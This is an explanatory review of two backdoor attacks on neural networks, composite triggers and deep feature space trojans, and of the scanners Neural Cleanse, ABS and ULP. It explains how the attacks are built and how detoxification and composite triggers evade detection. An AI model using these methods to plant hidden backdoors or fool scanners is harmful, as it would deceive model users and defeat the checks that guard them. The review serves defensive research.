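# Composite and deep feature space backdoors: two attacks co-authored by Yingqi Liu and what they show about detection

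## Backdoored networks and the scanners that look for triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network. The network answers ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives a wrong answer that the attacker picked in advance, called the target label. The standard example is a patch on an image. An attacker stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of some pictures of handwritten digits, relabels those pictures "4", and trains a digit classifier on the mixture. The trained classifier reads a clean 7 correctly but reads a 7 with the white square as a 4. Wang, Yao and colleagues built such a classifier in *Neural Cleanse* to test a detector. It labelled 98.54% of clean digits correctly, against 98.88% for a network without a backdoor. Its attack success rate, the share of inputs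 with the trigger that it assigned to the target label, was 99.90%.

A backdoor trigger works on almost any image because training taught the network to respond to it, whereas an adversarial example is an input altered slightly to fool a normal network, and the alteration usually works on only one image. Victim classes are those whose inputs the trigger pushes to the target label. In the simplest backdoors, every class except the target is a victim class, but other backdoors have only one or a few.

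Anyone who uses a network trained by somebody else, such as a contractor or the provider of a public download, is at risk because whoever controlled the training may have put in a backdoor. The user can run the model, inspect its weights, and test it on a modest set of correctly labelled inputs, but doesn't have the attacker's training data or know the trigger, which the attacker keeps secret until the attack. Because a backdoored model passes accuracy tests, the user needs a scanner, a method that examines a trained model for signs of a backdoor.

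The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced TrojAI, a multi-year competition built around this situation, in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology mixed clean models with backdoored ones, and research teams submitted scanners as sealed software packages. The packages ran on the institute's machines, without a network connection, on models the teams had never seen. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents and large language models. In their review of the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe two main ways to detect a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. Trigger inversion uses optimization to search for an input change that pushes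 many inputs to one label. They call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" of the competitive rounds, though it requires a lot of computation. They consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

Yingqi Liu, who took a doctorate at Purdue University under Xiangyu Zhang, has published both backdoor attacks and methods for detecting them. Liu was first author of *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2018, which showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a finished model without its original training data. Reese and colleagues list it among the foundational works of the field. Liu then turned to detection as first author of *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which presented a scanner at the CCS conference. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), on which Liu and Guangyu Shen share first authorship,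 added a test of whether an inverted trigger is natural or injected. It appeared at the CVPR conference in 2022 under another title. Liu's dissertation, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, covers both detection methods and reserves EX-RAY for complex triggers.

Other people led the two attacks that ABS missed. *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (2020) came from a group around Junyu Lin and Lei Xu at Nanjing University, with Liu as third of four authors. Its trigger is a combination of ordinary objects appearing together. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) describes the deep feature space trojan (DFST), which uses the style of a whole image as its trigger. Liu was second of four authors on that paper, after Siyuan Cheng of Purdue. Zhang is an author of all five papers.

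### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, a scanner from 2019, finds how small a change will push all inputs into each label, then checks whether one label needs a suspiciously small change. Making a clean digit classifier label every picture "4" requires painting over a good deal of each picture, but if the classifier has the white-square backdoor, changing a few pixels in a corner is enough.

The search has two unknowns. One is a pattern Δ, an image of the same size as the input. The other is a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far the pattern overwrites the picture there. A pixel x becomes

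x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a candidate label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f is the model, and the loss ℓ is small when the model assigns the changed image to t. The term |m| adds up the mask values, so it roughly counts the overwritten pixels, and λ is the price the search pays for each of them. The procedure adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the clean images still flip to t. The result is a compact trigger for that label and a number for its size. Neural Cleanse then starts again with the next label, until every label has a trigger.

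What remains is to decide whether the smallest trigger is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues take the median of all the sizes, then each size's distance from that median, then the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the trigger sizes follow a normal distribution. A label counts as infected if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

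An invented model has ten labels, with trigger sizes of 20, 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 102, 103, 105 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it are 79, 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 11, and their median, the MAD, is 4. The smallest trigger therefore scores 79 / (1.4826 × 4), about 13.3, and the scanner reports a backdoor aimed at that label. If the 20 were 96 instead, the median would still be 99, but the MAD would drop to 3.5. The smallest trigger, now 90, would score 9 / (1.4826 × 3.5), about 1.7, and the model would pass. The label with size 110 would score about 2.1, but the scanner ignores large triggers because they mean a label is hard to force. The scanner uses medians because a single tiny trigger barely moves them. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the 20 in the first model would lower the mean and raise the standard deviation, and so score only about 2.9.

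Wang and colleagues tested the scanner on six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored network had an index above 3, and every clean one stayed below 2. But in a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, the scanner flagged the attack's target label and 23 others. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, about 29 of the 1,283 labels would fall that far below the median by chance, so 23 is not very surprising, although the clean version of the same network had none. Wang and colleagues did not consider the extra flags a practical problem, arguing that it really is easier to make the network output the flagged labels than the rest.

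The inverted trigger can look different from the attacker's. For the white squares, it was in the right place and had roughly the right shape. For two face recognition models from the 2018 trojaning paper, it appeared elsewhere in the image and was much smaller than the original, at less than a tenth of the size in one case (311 against 3,481, measured by the mask) and about a sixth in the other. The search finds the smallest change that activates the backdoor, and training may have left a smaller one than the attacker intended.

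The method also weakens as triggers get larger. On a traffic-sign classifier with 32 × 32 pixel images, when the trigger was a white square larger than 14 × 14, the inverted trigger for the backdoored label was as big as those for clean labels, and the index fell below 2. The limit varies with the task. The scanner still caught triggers covering 39% of the image in the 1,283-label face model, but only up to 18% in the digit classifier. Wang and colleagues observed that people notice large triggers more easily, but that there might be ways to make a larger trigger inconspicuous. If a backdoor has a single victim class, the scanner has to search every pair of source and target labels. This multiplies the work by the number of labels, and the full search on the face model took 5.2 hours even without pairing labels.

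### ABS

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts with the neurons inside the network. It is named after a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers pass a current through selected brain cells and watch what the person or animal does. An artificial neuron outputs a number, called its activation. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to respond to one fixed trigger will probably represent that trigger in one neuron or a small set. Setting such a neuron's activation to the right value should then make the network output the target label for any picture.

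ABS runs the model on a clean image and records the activations. It then varies one neuron's activation, holding the others in its layer at their recorded values, and recomputes the model's outputs. In the paper's small example, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image. When ABS raises it to near 70, the output for "car" jumps from 0.1 to 1.2 and the model changes its answer. Plotted against the neuron's activation, each output is a curve made of straight segments. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the depth of the network, so ABS samples the curve instead of computing it exactly, and takes extra points where it bends.

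Many healthy neurons also raise some label's score, so ABS uses two rules to filter out many of them. For each label, it counts only a neuron's weakest effect across the clean images, because a backdoor neuron should work on all of them. It then ranks neurons by the gap between the label they raise most and the label they raise second most, because a neuron that represents a feature shared by several classes tends to raise those classes together. The ten highest-ranked neurons go on to the next stage.

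ABS then tries to reconstruct a trigger for each candidate neuron. Like Neural Cleanse, it adjusts a mask and a pattern, but it does so to raise the candidate's activation while changing the other neurons in the layer as little as possible. It also keeps the mask small, with a heavy penalty above a set maximum size. This search usually fails for a benign neuron, because several neurons respond to the same part of the image and no patch changes one of them alone. ABS can also search for a simple transformation of the whole image instead of a patch, so it can handle triggers such as Instagram filters.

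In the last step, ABS applies the inverted trigger to clean inputs that the search did not use and measures what share flips to the target label. Liu and colleagues call this share REASR, the attack success rate of reverse engineered trojan triggers. The verdict depends on whether a candidate's REASR is an outlier compared with the scores of 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model.

In 2019 Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, when most defences had been tested on fewer than ten, and gave it one clean image per label. The backdoored models scored 90% or more in every group except one, an object detector at 77%, and most reached 100%. The paper reports the highest score in each group of clean models, which ranged from 33% to 80% in the groups of 20. The scores of 80% came from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs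 in ten classes. Some of the high-scoring "triggers" in clean models looked like deer antlers, because most deer in the collection have antlers and the models had learned to treat them as almost conclusive evidence of a deer.

Neural Cleanse did much worse than ABS in the same paper. On CIFAR-10, with patch and perturbation triggers covering about 6% of the image, it found the backdoor in 60% to 73% of cases when it had the whole training set, and in 7% to 27% when it had one image per label. The corresponding figures for ABS are 98% to 100%. The measures are not quite the same, since the ABS figures are average REASR scores and the Neural Cleanse figures are rates of correct detection. The trigger size was also at the limit of what Neural Cleanse could handle on that data. ABS was probably the better scanner for those models, but the size of its advantage is less certain.

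### From a small trigger to a verdict

Each scanner produces a change to the input that pushes many images to one label. Inferring a backdoor from that change depends on assumptions about what clean models are like.

Every model has such a change for every label if the change can be any size. Cheng and colleagues note in passing that the trigger could cover the entire input. For example, any competent classifier will answer "4" if a complete picture of a 4 is pasted over each image. Finding a trigger is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if the trigger is small. Neural Cleanse accounts for this by penalizing large masks and comparing mask sizes across labels, and ABS does so by capping the mask size.

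A small trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if injected triggers are smaller than natural ones, which work because of ordinary differences between classes, as the antlers do. Both scanners rely on this size difference, as Liu and colleagues later wrote in the EX-RAY paper. The ABS paper had already noted that attackers may not care much about a trigger's size, because it plays no part in the model's normal work and nobody sees it before the attack. This weakens the usual argument that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice. Natural triggers can also be small. When Liu and colleagues scanned 30 models from a public collection, they found an age classifier that put 88.1% of test pictures in the 25–32 age group when a patch covering at most 6% of the image was added. They judged the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", but could not tell which.

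ABS also assumes that an injected trigger leaves a few abnormal neurons and that stimulating one of them is enough to expose it. Lin and colleagues point out that those neurons must also have fairly low activation on ordinary features, or they would not look abnormal. Liu and colleagues tested the assumption by training models with an added penalty meant to prevent single neurons from looking abnormal. ABS still detected these models once it examined 40 candidates instead of ten. Stimulating groups of neurons would relax the assumption, but there are far too many possible groups to search without some way of narrowing them down. The 2019 paper also excluded combinations of several triggers and any image transformation too complex for a single layer to express. Within two years, the composite attack and DFST had produced working backdoors in those two excluded categories.

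## Composite backdoors: triggers made from a combination of ordinary objects

A composite backdoor activates when one input combines ordinary features of two or more classes that the model already knows. Lin and colleagues planted one in a face recognition model. The model recognised the actor Aaron Eckhart and the politician Lopez Obrador separately, but when both were in the picture it named a third person, Casy Preslar. They planted another in an object detector, a network that finds and names the objects in a picture. When a person held an umbrella overhead, the detector reported a traffic light. It did not do so when the picture contained people and an umbrella but nobody held the umbrella overhead.

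The attack also works on text. A backdoored news classifier labeled world news and sports news correctly, but labeled as business a passage that moved from one topic to the other. No particular word triggered the error. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) later applied combined triggers to prompts.

### A rule over classes the model already knows

A patch trigger such as the white square has the same pixels every time. An attacker can use a picture of a real object as the patch, such as one frontal photograph of a person, but the model then learns that photograph and may not react to the same person in profile. In the composite face model, any photographs of the two people can serve as the trigger.

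Patch attackers also have a reason to avoid objects the model is supposed to recognise. If Eckhart's face were the trigger for "Preslar", the model would have to learn two labels for the same face, and its accuracy on Eckhart would drop. A composite backdoor avoids this conflict because each face alone keeps its own label. The combination is also normal subject matter for the model. Someone who inspects a suspicious photograph finds two people and no odd sticker, so the attacker has less need to keep the trigger small.

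Lin and colleagues call the result an "XOR-like condition". XOR, or exclusive or, is the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here the model gives its ordinary answer when exactly one of the two people is present, and the target label when both are. (The condition for the target label, taken by itself, is a plain "and".)

The attack builds on how classifiers already handle pictures of two subjects. A classifier scores every label and reports the highest, and when a picture contains two subjects it was trained to recognize, both of their labels score high. With invented numbers, a clean model might score a picture of both men at 9 for Eckhart, 8 for Obrador and 1 for Preslar, and so report "Eckhart". The backdoored model would raise Preslar to 10 for that picture but keep it near 1 for a picture of either man alone. Lin and colleagues draw this as a map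 on which each label has a region, and the backdoor assigns the strip between the two trigger classes to the target label. Few ordinary inputs fall in that strip, which probably explains why the model's normal accuracy hardly drops.

In what Lin and colleagues call the trigger-only mode, the combination is the whole input, as when Eckhart and Obrador are the only people in the photograph. This mode makes little sense for a trigger like a white square, which means nothing by itself. In the trigger+other mode, which conventional backdoors also use, the combination appears alongside another subject. The model labels a photograph of someone else "Preslar" because Eckhart and Obrador are in the background.

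### Results on seven tasks

Lin and colleagues tested four classifiers and three object detectors. The detectors' scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present, locates them more accurately and reports fewer that aren't there.

| Task | Clean model, ordinary inputs | Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | Attack, combination alone | Attack, combination plus another subject |
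|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | not tested |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| News topics | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Object detection (COCO) | 0.568 mAP | 0.567 mAP | 0.721 mAP | not applicable |
| Object detection (VOC) | 0.737 mAP | 0.734 mAP | 0.678 mAP | not applicable |
| Object detection (ILSVRC) | 0.646 mAP | 0.632 mAP | 0.536 mAP | not applicable |

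The backdoors slightly reduced performance on ordinary inputs. The largest drop among the classifiers was 1.2 points, on news topics, and the largest overall was 1.4 points of mAP.

The paper's headline success rate of 76.5% is the average of its seven results for the combination alone, with a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.721 counted as 72.1%. But mAP is not the share of inputs on which the attack worked, so the combined average has no clear meaning. The four classifiers average 85.5%, and the three detectors average 0.645 mAP. On COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the backdoored detectors scored higher on the planted objects than on ordinary ones (0.721 against 0.567).

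Adding another subject lowered the success rate by about five points on both faces and news. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the other subject's features, which weaken the combination's effect. They did not try this mode on the small photographs and traffic signs, which have too little room for another subject. The mode does not apply to object detectors, because they classify each object separately.

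The detector results are the best evidence that the attack works on natural scenes, because the test images were photographs in which the objects actually appeared together. The umbrella backdoor scored 0.769. Other backdoors caused a person walking a dog to be labelled a stop sign (0.75) and a cake with a knife to be labelled a bowl (0.645). The ILSVRC detector labelled a keyboard with a mouse as a toaster (0.521). Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker ILSVRC results to that dataset's poorer annotations.

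The main tests of the face and news classifiers used faces pasted into other photographs and passages spliced from two articles. Because these inputs were artificial, Lin and colleagues also made some more natural face images by hand. The attack succeeded on 8 of 9 with the combination alone and on 7 of 9 with another person present. Nine images are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since 8 of 9 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. The news backdoor also worked on a few handwritten passages that changed topic with phrases such as "by the way", and the umbrella backdoor worked on a few new photographs.

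The face backdoor remained effective across variations of the attack. Its success rate was 85.0% when the trigger required three people instead of two, and 83.6% when it required four. A model with three separate combinations, each aimed at a different person, reached 84.4%. The relative size and position of the faces had little effect on the success rate.

Lin and colleagues also attacked face verification, where a network decides whether two photographs show the same person, even if it never saw that person in training. The attack succeeded in 80.1% of cases, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 88.6%. They warn that an attacker could break into a system that uses a backdoored face model for authentication.

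The attack requires the original training data, which restricts it to people who have that data, such as a contractor hired to train the model. Liu's 2018 trojaning attack did not need the original data, and Lin and colleagues tried to do without it too by reconstructing images from the model. The resulting models responded poorly to the trigger and lost accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the reconstructed images were too alike to teach the model the many different appearances of the same combination.

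### What the two scanners found

Lin and colleagues report that neither Neural Cleanse nor ABS could detect any of the injected backdoors. That is true of the models they scanned, but they scanned only a few.

Lin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, the anomaly index was 1.26 for the backdoored model and 1.37 for the clean one. On traffic signs, it was 1.60 for the backdoored model and 1.57 for the clean one. All four values are below the detection threshold of 2. The scans of the backdoored face model and its clean counterpart were both unfinished after four days, so we can't infer anything about the attack from the timeout. Wang and colleagues had scanned a face model with as many labels in a few hours.

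Lin and colleagues ran ABS only on CIFAR-10 because the public version supported no other dataset. Its inverted triggers flipped 22% of clean images in the backdoored model and 24% in the clean one (REASR of 0.22 and 0.24), whereas patch backdoors often score above 0.9. Its search for a transformation of the whole image scored 0 on both models. They did not scan the news classifier or the detectors. The claim therefore rests on two results from Neural Cleanse and one from ABS.

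Follow-up measurements support the result. The researchers tracked the size of the smallest trigger Neural Cleanse could find as its search went on. In a model with a patch backdoor, the size soon fell to an exceptionally small value. In the composite model, it stayed close to the size found in a clean model, and ten other models showed the same pattern. They also found that a patch trigger sharply raised activations inside the network, while the composite trigger caused no obvious increase. The composite backdoor reused neurons that already responded to ordinary features, so ABS did not flag them as abnormal.

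Two years later, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger test in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, the conference version of the EX-RAY paper. They ran ABS on 100 models with composite backdoors and 100 clean ones, spread over five datasets, using the limit on trigger size that worked best for ABS. It flagged 71 of the backdoored models, but also 45 of the clean ones. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 70% across the datasets, compared with 50% for guessing, while ABS combined with EX-RAY reached 83% to 88%. ABS can therefore often find a trigger in models with composite backdoors, but it also finds one in nearly half of the clean models, so its verdict is of little use.

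One of their examples helps explain why trigger size is a poor guide to whether a model has a backdoor. In a backdoored face model, adding Barbara Bush to a photograph of George H. W. Bush makes the model label it "George W. Bush". Her face is the whole trigger for photographs of the father, but the trigger for anyone else's photograph would need both parents. A scanner that searches for one change that works on every class therefore has to find two faces, and even a search limited to the father's photographs has to find one. But in a clean model, pasting in the face of George W. Bush would probably produce the same label. The injected trigger is at least as large as this natural one, so size doesn't distinguish them.

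The problem persisted after these two scanners. In 2026, Reese and colleagues still listed triggers designed to be indistinguishable from ordinary data among the cases where inversion can work poorly.

### The price of evading ABS

Lin and colleagues trained several versions of the CIFAR-10 model that classify an image combining an airplane and a car as a bird. The images are only 32 pixels wide and one object nearly fills each image, so two objects don't fit side by side. Each test image instead joined half of one picture to half of another, leaving a visible seam where the pixel values changed abruptly.

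One version reached a success rate of 98.4%, but largely because it had learned to classify images with a seam as birds. ABS caught it with a REASR of 1.0, reconstructing the trigger as a straight line in the position of the seam. The version that evaded ABS did not depend on the seam like this and reached only 80.8%. Another version had a similar success rate, 79.9%, but ABS caught it because its search for whole-image transformations had picked up the seams as a kind of filter. Detection therefore depended on whether the model had learned some single feature that ABS could reconstruct, and a lower success rate alone was not enough to hide a backdoor.

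The 17.6-point gap between the first two versions is partly the result of making the backdoor harder to detect. A seam is a simple, constant cue, so a network can learn it more reliably than the combination of an airplane and a car, but ABS can find it for the same reason. The gap probably overstates this effect, because every image used to measure the 98.4% had a seam. That version was partly a patch backdoor triggered by the seam, so it might do much worse on a natural photograph of an airplane and a car.

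### A defence that counts predictions

Lin and colleagues also proposed a defence, which looks for suspicious pairs of classes instead of reconstructing a trigger. The defender repeatedly combines two random test images and records the model's prediction. For each class, the defender then counts how often the model predicts each label when the mixture includes an image of that class.

A clean model should mostly classify mixtures containing an airplane as "airplane" or as the other class in the mixture. The backdoored CIFAR-10 model outputs "bird" too often for mixtures containing airplanes and for those containing cars. Suppose a clean model outputs each of the two classes in a mixture half the time. Each of the other nine classes then accounts for about 5% of the outputs for airplane mixtures. One airplane mixture in ten contains a car, and if about 80% of those produce "bird", the share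 of "bird" rises from 5% to about 13%. The defence turns such excesses into candidate rules ("airplane and car give bird") and scores each rule by how strongly the counts support it.

A threshold on this score completely separated four clean CIFAR-10 models from six backdoored ones. The defence also caught all six backdoored versions from the experiments with the seam and related variations when the defender had the full validation set. However, the sample was small and Lin and colleagues chose the threshold after computing the scores, so it is uncertain how well it would work on new models.

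The method also depends on how the attacker combined the images, which a real defender would have to guess. Backdoored models scored high when the defender joined images in the same way, but low when the defender cut them along a diagonal instead. This raises doubt about whether the CIFAR-10 model had learned to react to any airplane together with any car, because the shape of the cut should then matter less. It may have learned something closer to "airplane and car, joined in this way", although the diagonal cut may also have removed too much of each object.

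Computing time is another obstacle. Ten classes form 45 pairs, but the 1,283 people in the face model form 822,403. Lin and colleagues could not complete the defence on that model, where it would have taken more than 11 hours. The defence also handles only pairs, although their own face backdoors worked with three or four people. To cover every group of three in the face model, it would have to check about 351 million combinations.

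Lin and colleagues called the method preliminary and asked for better ones, but few have appeared. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026) treat the composite attack as a well-known example of a semantic backdoor, which responds to natural but unusual inputs. They write that detecting such backdoors has received relatively little attention and that the TrojAI model pool contains no examples of them. They know of only one method, EX-RAY, whose developers claim it can detect composite attacks.

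## Deep feature space backdoors: triggers spread through the style of an image

In a deep feature space trojan (DFST), the trigger is the style of a whole picture, whereas a composite trigger depends on what the picture shows. Cheng and colleagues used sunset light as the trigger. The backdoored model labels an ordinary photograph of a traffic sign correctly, but gives the target label when the same photograph has sunset colours.

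The attacker makes the altered pictures with an image generator, a second neural network that redraws any photograph in the chosen style. The generator changes each pixel based on the rest of the picture, so it alters a pale sky differently from a dark road. The attacker keeps the generator secret and runs an input through it to set off the backdoor. As with the composite attack, the attacker needs the training data and control over training. Every class except the target is a victim class.

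Cheng and colleagues measured success only on pictures from the generator, so the paper doesn't show whether a real sunset would also activate the backdoor. If it did, the model would make mistakes on ordinary evening photographs, and users might notice. Otherwise, the model has probably learned some peculiarity of the generator's output rather than the style a person would describe.

### A definition that also covers patches

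Cheng and colleagues call an attack stealthy if T(x), the altered version of an image x, still looks like a natural member of x's correct class y. Formally, the pair (T(x), y) follows the same distribution as ordinary images and their labels, so a perfect classifier would give x and T(x) the same label. They call an attack a feature space attack if the difference between T(x) and x varies with x.

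The second definition is broader than it sounds. In the formula for a patch trigger, x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ, the change to the image is

x′ − x = m · (Δ − x)

and this still contains x. If black is 0 and white is 1, a white square changes a black pixel by 1 but a light grey pixel of 0.9 by only 0.1. The change therefore differs from image to image, and an ordinary patch attack is a feature space attack. This calculation is not in the paper, though it agrees with a remark there that existing pixel attacks are instances of feature space attacks too. A trigger that adds the same amounts to every image would fall outside the definition, but the white square does not.

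Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and one pattern that together describe the trigger. Such a pair can describe the white square, because the pixels under it end up the same in every picture, but not sunset light, because the result at each pixel depends on the original picture.

Later papers use the term "feature space" loosely. WaNet, for example, is an attack that warps the image slightly. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) discusses it under input-space attacks in one passage and calls it a feature space attack in another.

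### The purple shortcut

In the first stage of the attack, the model trains on ordinary pictures mixed with sunset-style pictures that carry the target label. One model trained this way learned the purplish cast of the altered pictures instead of the full sunset style, so a plain purple filter was enough to produce the target label. ABS detected this backdoor because its search for whole-image transformations found an equivalent of that filter. The seam in the composite CIFAR-10 model was a similar shortcut.

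In controlled detoxification, Cheng and colleagues look for these shortcuts, simple features that set off the backdoor by themselves, and train the model further not to rely on them. They repeat this until they find no more or run out of computing budget. The full sunset style still triggers the backdoor. In their example, the shortcuts from the first two rounds were mostly colour filters, and the third round's were subtler.

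They also examined the neurons of a traffic-sign classifier after each round. The number that reacted very differently to altered pictures fell, especially in the early layers, and the number from which they could reconstruct a working trigger fell faster. They concluded that the remaining neurons represent the trigger jointly, so optimizing one neuron at a time, as ABS does, no longer recovers it.

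### Results on nine classifiers

The accuracy and success figures below describe the models after the first stage, before detoxification.

| Task | Network | Clean model, ordinary inputs | Backdoored model, ordinary inputs | Attack success | Neural Cleanse index | ABS before detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 91.4% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 1.63 | flagged |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 92.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 1.85 | flagged |
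| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% | 1.79 | flagged |
| Traffic signs | NiN | 96.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 1.85 | flagged |
| Traffic signs | VGG | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 1.53 | flagged |
| Traffic signs | ResNet32 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 1.92 | missed |
| Faces | VGG | 83.1% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 1.44 | missed |
| Faces | ResNet50 | 81.9% | 79.4% | 92.0% | 1.80 | missed |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 1.31 | missed |

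The attack succeeded on 85.2% to 99.9% of altered images, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by at most 2.5 points. Cheng and colleagues used 200 test images per task, so a figure such as 85.2% is uncertain by about five points either way. The face task had 20 people and the ImageNet task had ten classes, which makes both much easier than the full datasets.

The six CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models lost little attack success or accuracy through detoxification. Afterwards, their attack success rates were 97.0% to 99.9%, and their accuracy was at most 1.8 points below that of the clean models. The paper gives no such figures for the face and ImageNet models.

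### Why Neural Cleanse and ABS missed the backdoors

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the nine models. Cheng and colleagues explain that the style changes the whole image, so a fixed pattern with the same effect has to be very large, and the target label's trigger is not unusually small. The examples they show fit this explanation. The highest index, 1.92, is close to the threshold of 2, but they list no indices for the clean versions of the models, so we can't tell whether it was a near miss or an ordinary score for that classifier.

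ABS flagged five of the nine models before detoxification and none afterwards. Those five are good evidence that detoxification works against ABS. ABS missed the backdoors in the other four even before detoxification, and the paper does not explain why. Those models may have learned something too complex for the simple transformations that ABS can express, or ABS may work poorly on those networks whatever the trigger. Scanning the same networks with patch backdoors would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

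*WaNet* (2021), which introduced the warping attack, states that all earlier defences assume triggers are image patches. That is true of Neural Cleanse but too strong for ABS, which could recover the purple filter.

### ULP, a scanner that learns from example models

The third scanner, Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), does not reconstruct a trigger. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, treat detection as a classification problem in which the things to classify are whole models. The defender first collects many example models, some clean and some backdoored. An optimization then looks for a few test images z₁, …, z_M to which the two groups respond differently, and at the same time trains a small classifier h to read the responses. It minimizes

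Σₙ L(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ · Σₘ R(zₘ)

Here fₙ is the n-th example model, and fₙ(z) is its list of scores for an image z, one per label. The value cₙ indicates whether the model has a backdoor, and the loss L is small when h correctly predicts cₙ. R penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

To scan a new model, the defender runs the test images through it and passes the scores to h. Ten images or fewer were enough. The scan needs no clean images and took about 20 milliseconds for a traffic-sign model, compared with about 30 minutes for the variant of Neural Cleanse that Kolouri and colleagues used for comparison. They explain that each test image becomes a collection of many possible triggers, so a backdoored model is likely to react to something in it.

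Kolouri and colleagues tested ULP on models whose triggers were small patches, 5 × 5 or 7 × 7 pixels, and used different patches in the training and test models. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scanner scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one. With ten test images, the AUC was close to 1 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two kinds of traffic-sign network, and 0.92 for a dataset of 200 everyday classes. But on traffic signs, the AUC was only 0.83 when ULP was trained on models with 7 × 7 patches and tested on models with 5 × 5 ones, and 0.80 the other way round. An attacker with full access to the detector could also train models that evaded it.

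If a different patch size affects ULP that much, a sunset style is probably even harder for it to detect. Cheng and colleagues trained ULP on the 1,000 models of the first TrojAI round, half of them backdoored. It reached 95% accuracy on these training models, but flagged none of the three DFST models they tried, two for faces and one for ImageNet. Every trigger in that TrojAI round was a polygon of a single colour, according to NIST's documentation, *image-classification-jun2020* (2020), so ULP had never trained on a style trigger. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that making enough DFST models to train on would have taken too many resources.

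This is the weakest of the three scanner tests, because the models differed in more than their triggers. The TrojAI models sorted synthetic traffic signs into five classes, while the DFST models recognised 20 people or ten kinds of object. In ULP's standard form, the length of h's input depends on the number of labels, so a detector trained on five-label models needs some adaptation to work on the others. The paper doesn't describe that adaptation or report a test of ULP on face models with polygon triggers. ULP might have failed on those too.

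### How well the trigger hides

Cheng and colleagues write that people can hardly tell when an image carries the trigger. They support this with sample pictures, which they argue look more natural than pictures with patches, Instagram filters or artificial reflections. The paper reports no study with human viewers.

Anyone can see the sunset colours that act as the trigger, but the attacker hopes viewers will take them for evening light. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) is therefore wrong to call the trigger "invisible". Zhao (2022) warns in *DEFEAT*, a paper on a rival attack, that detoxification may make the altered images easier to notice.

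The paper measures whether clean models still recognise the altered images. They correctly labelled 55% to 88% of the DFST images, compared with 16% to 68% for Instagram filters and 41% to 67% for reflections. DFST scored higher than both on eight of the nine networks. On ImageNet it scored slightly lower, at 65% against 68% for filters and 67% for reflections.

These scores fall well short of the paper's own definition of stealth, under which a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy. The clean models lost between 2 points (on faces) and 38 points (on traffic signs) compared with unaltered images. Cheng and colleagues consider the losses reasonable because the models had never seen the sunset style in training. That is fair, but the same could be said of filters and reflections. The test is also weak evidence of whether a person would notice the change. A classifier might still label a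 photograph of a dog dyed bright green "dog", even though no person would think it looked natural.

### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, did not remove the backdoor. After two versions of this training, the attack still succeeded on 94.3% to 99.8% of altered images in the six models tested. It held up better than a simple colour filter, whose success rate fell as low as 41.6%, but no better than a patch trigger such as an ordinary watermark, whose rate stayed at 99.2% or more.

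Cheng and colleagues also flipped, shrank and recoloured the altered images before classification, and concluded that none of these changes weakened the attack. Most had little effect, but in one test with added noise the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 71%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 65%.

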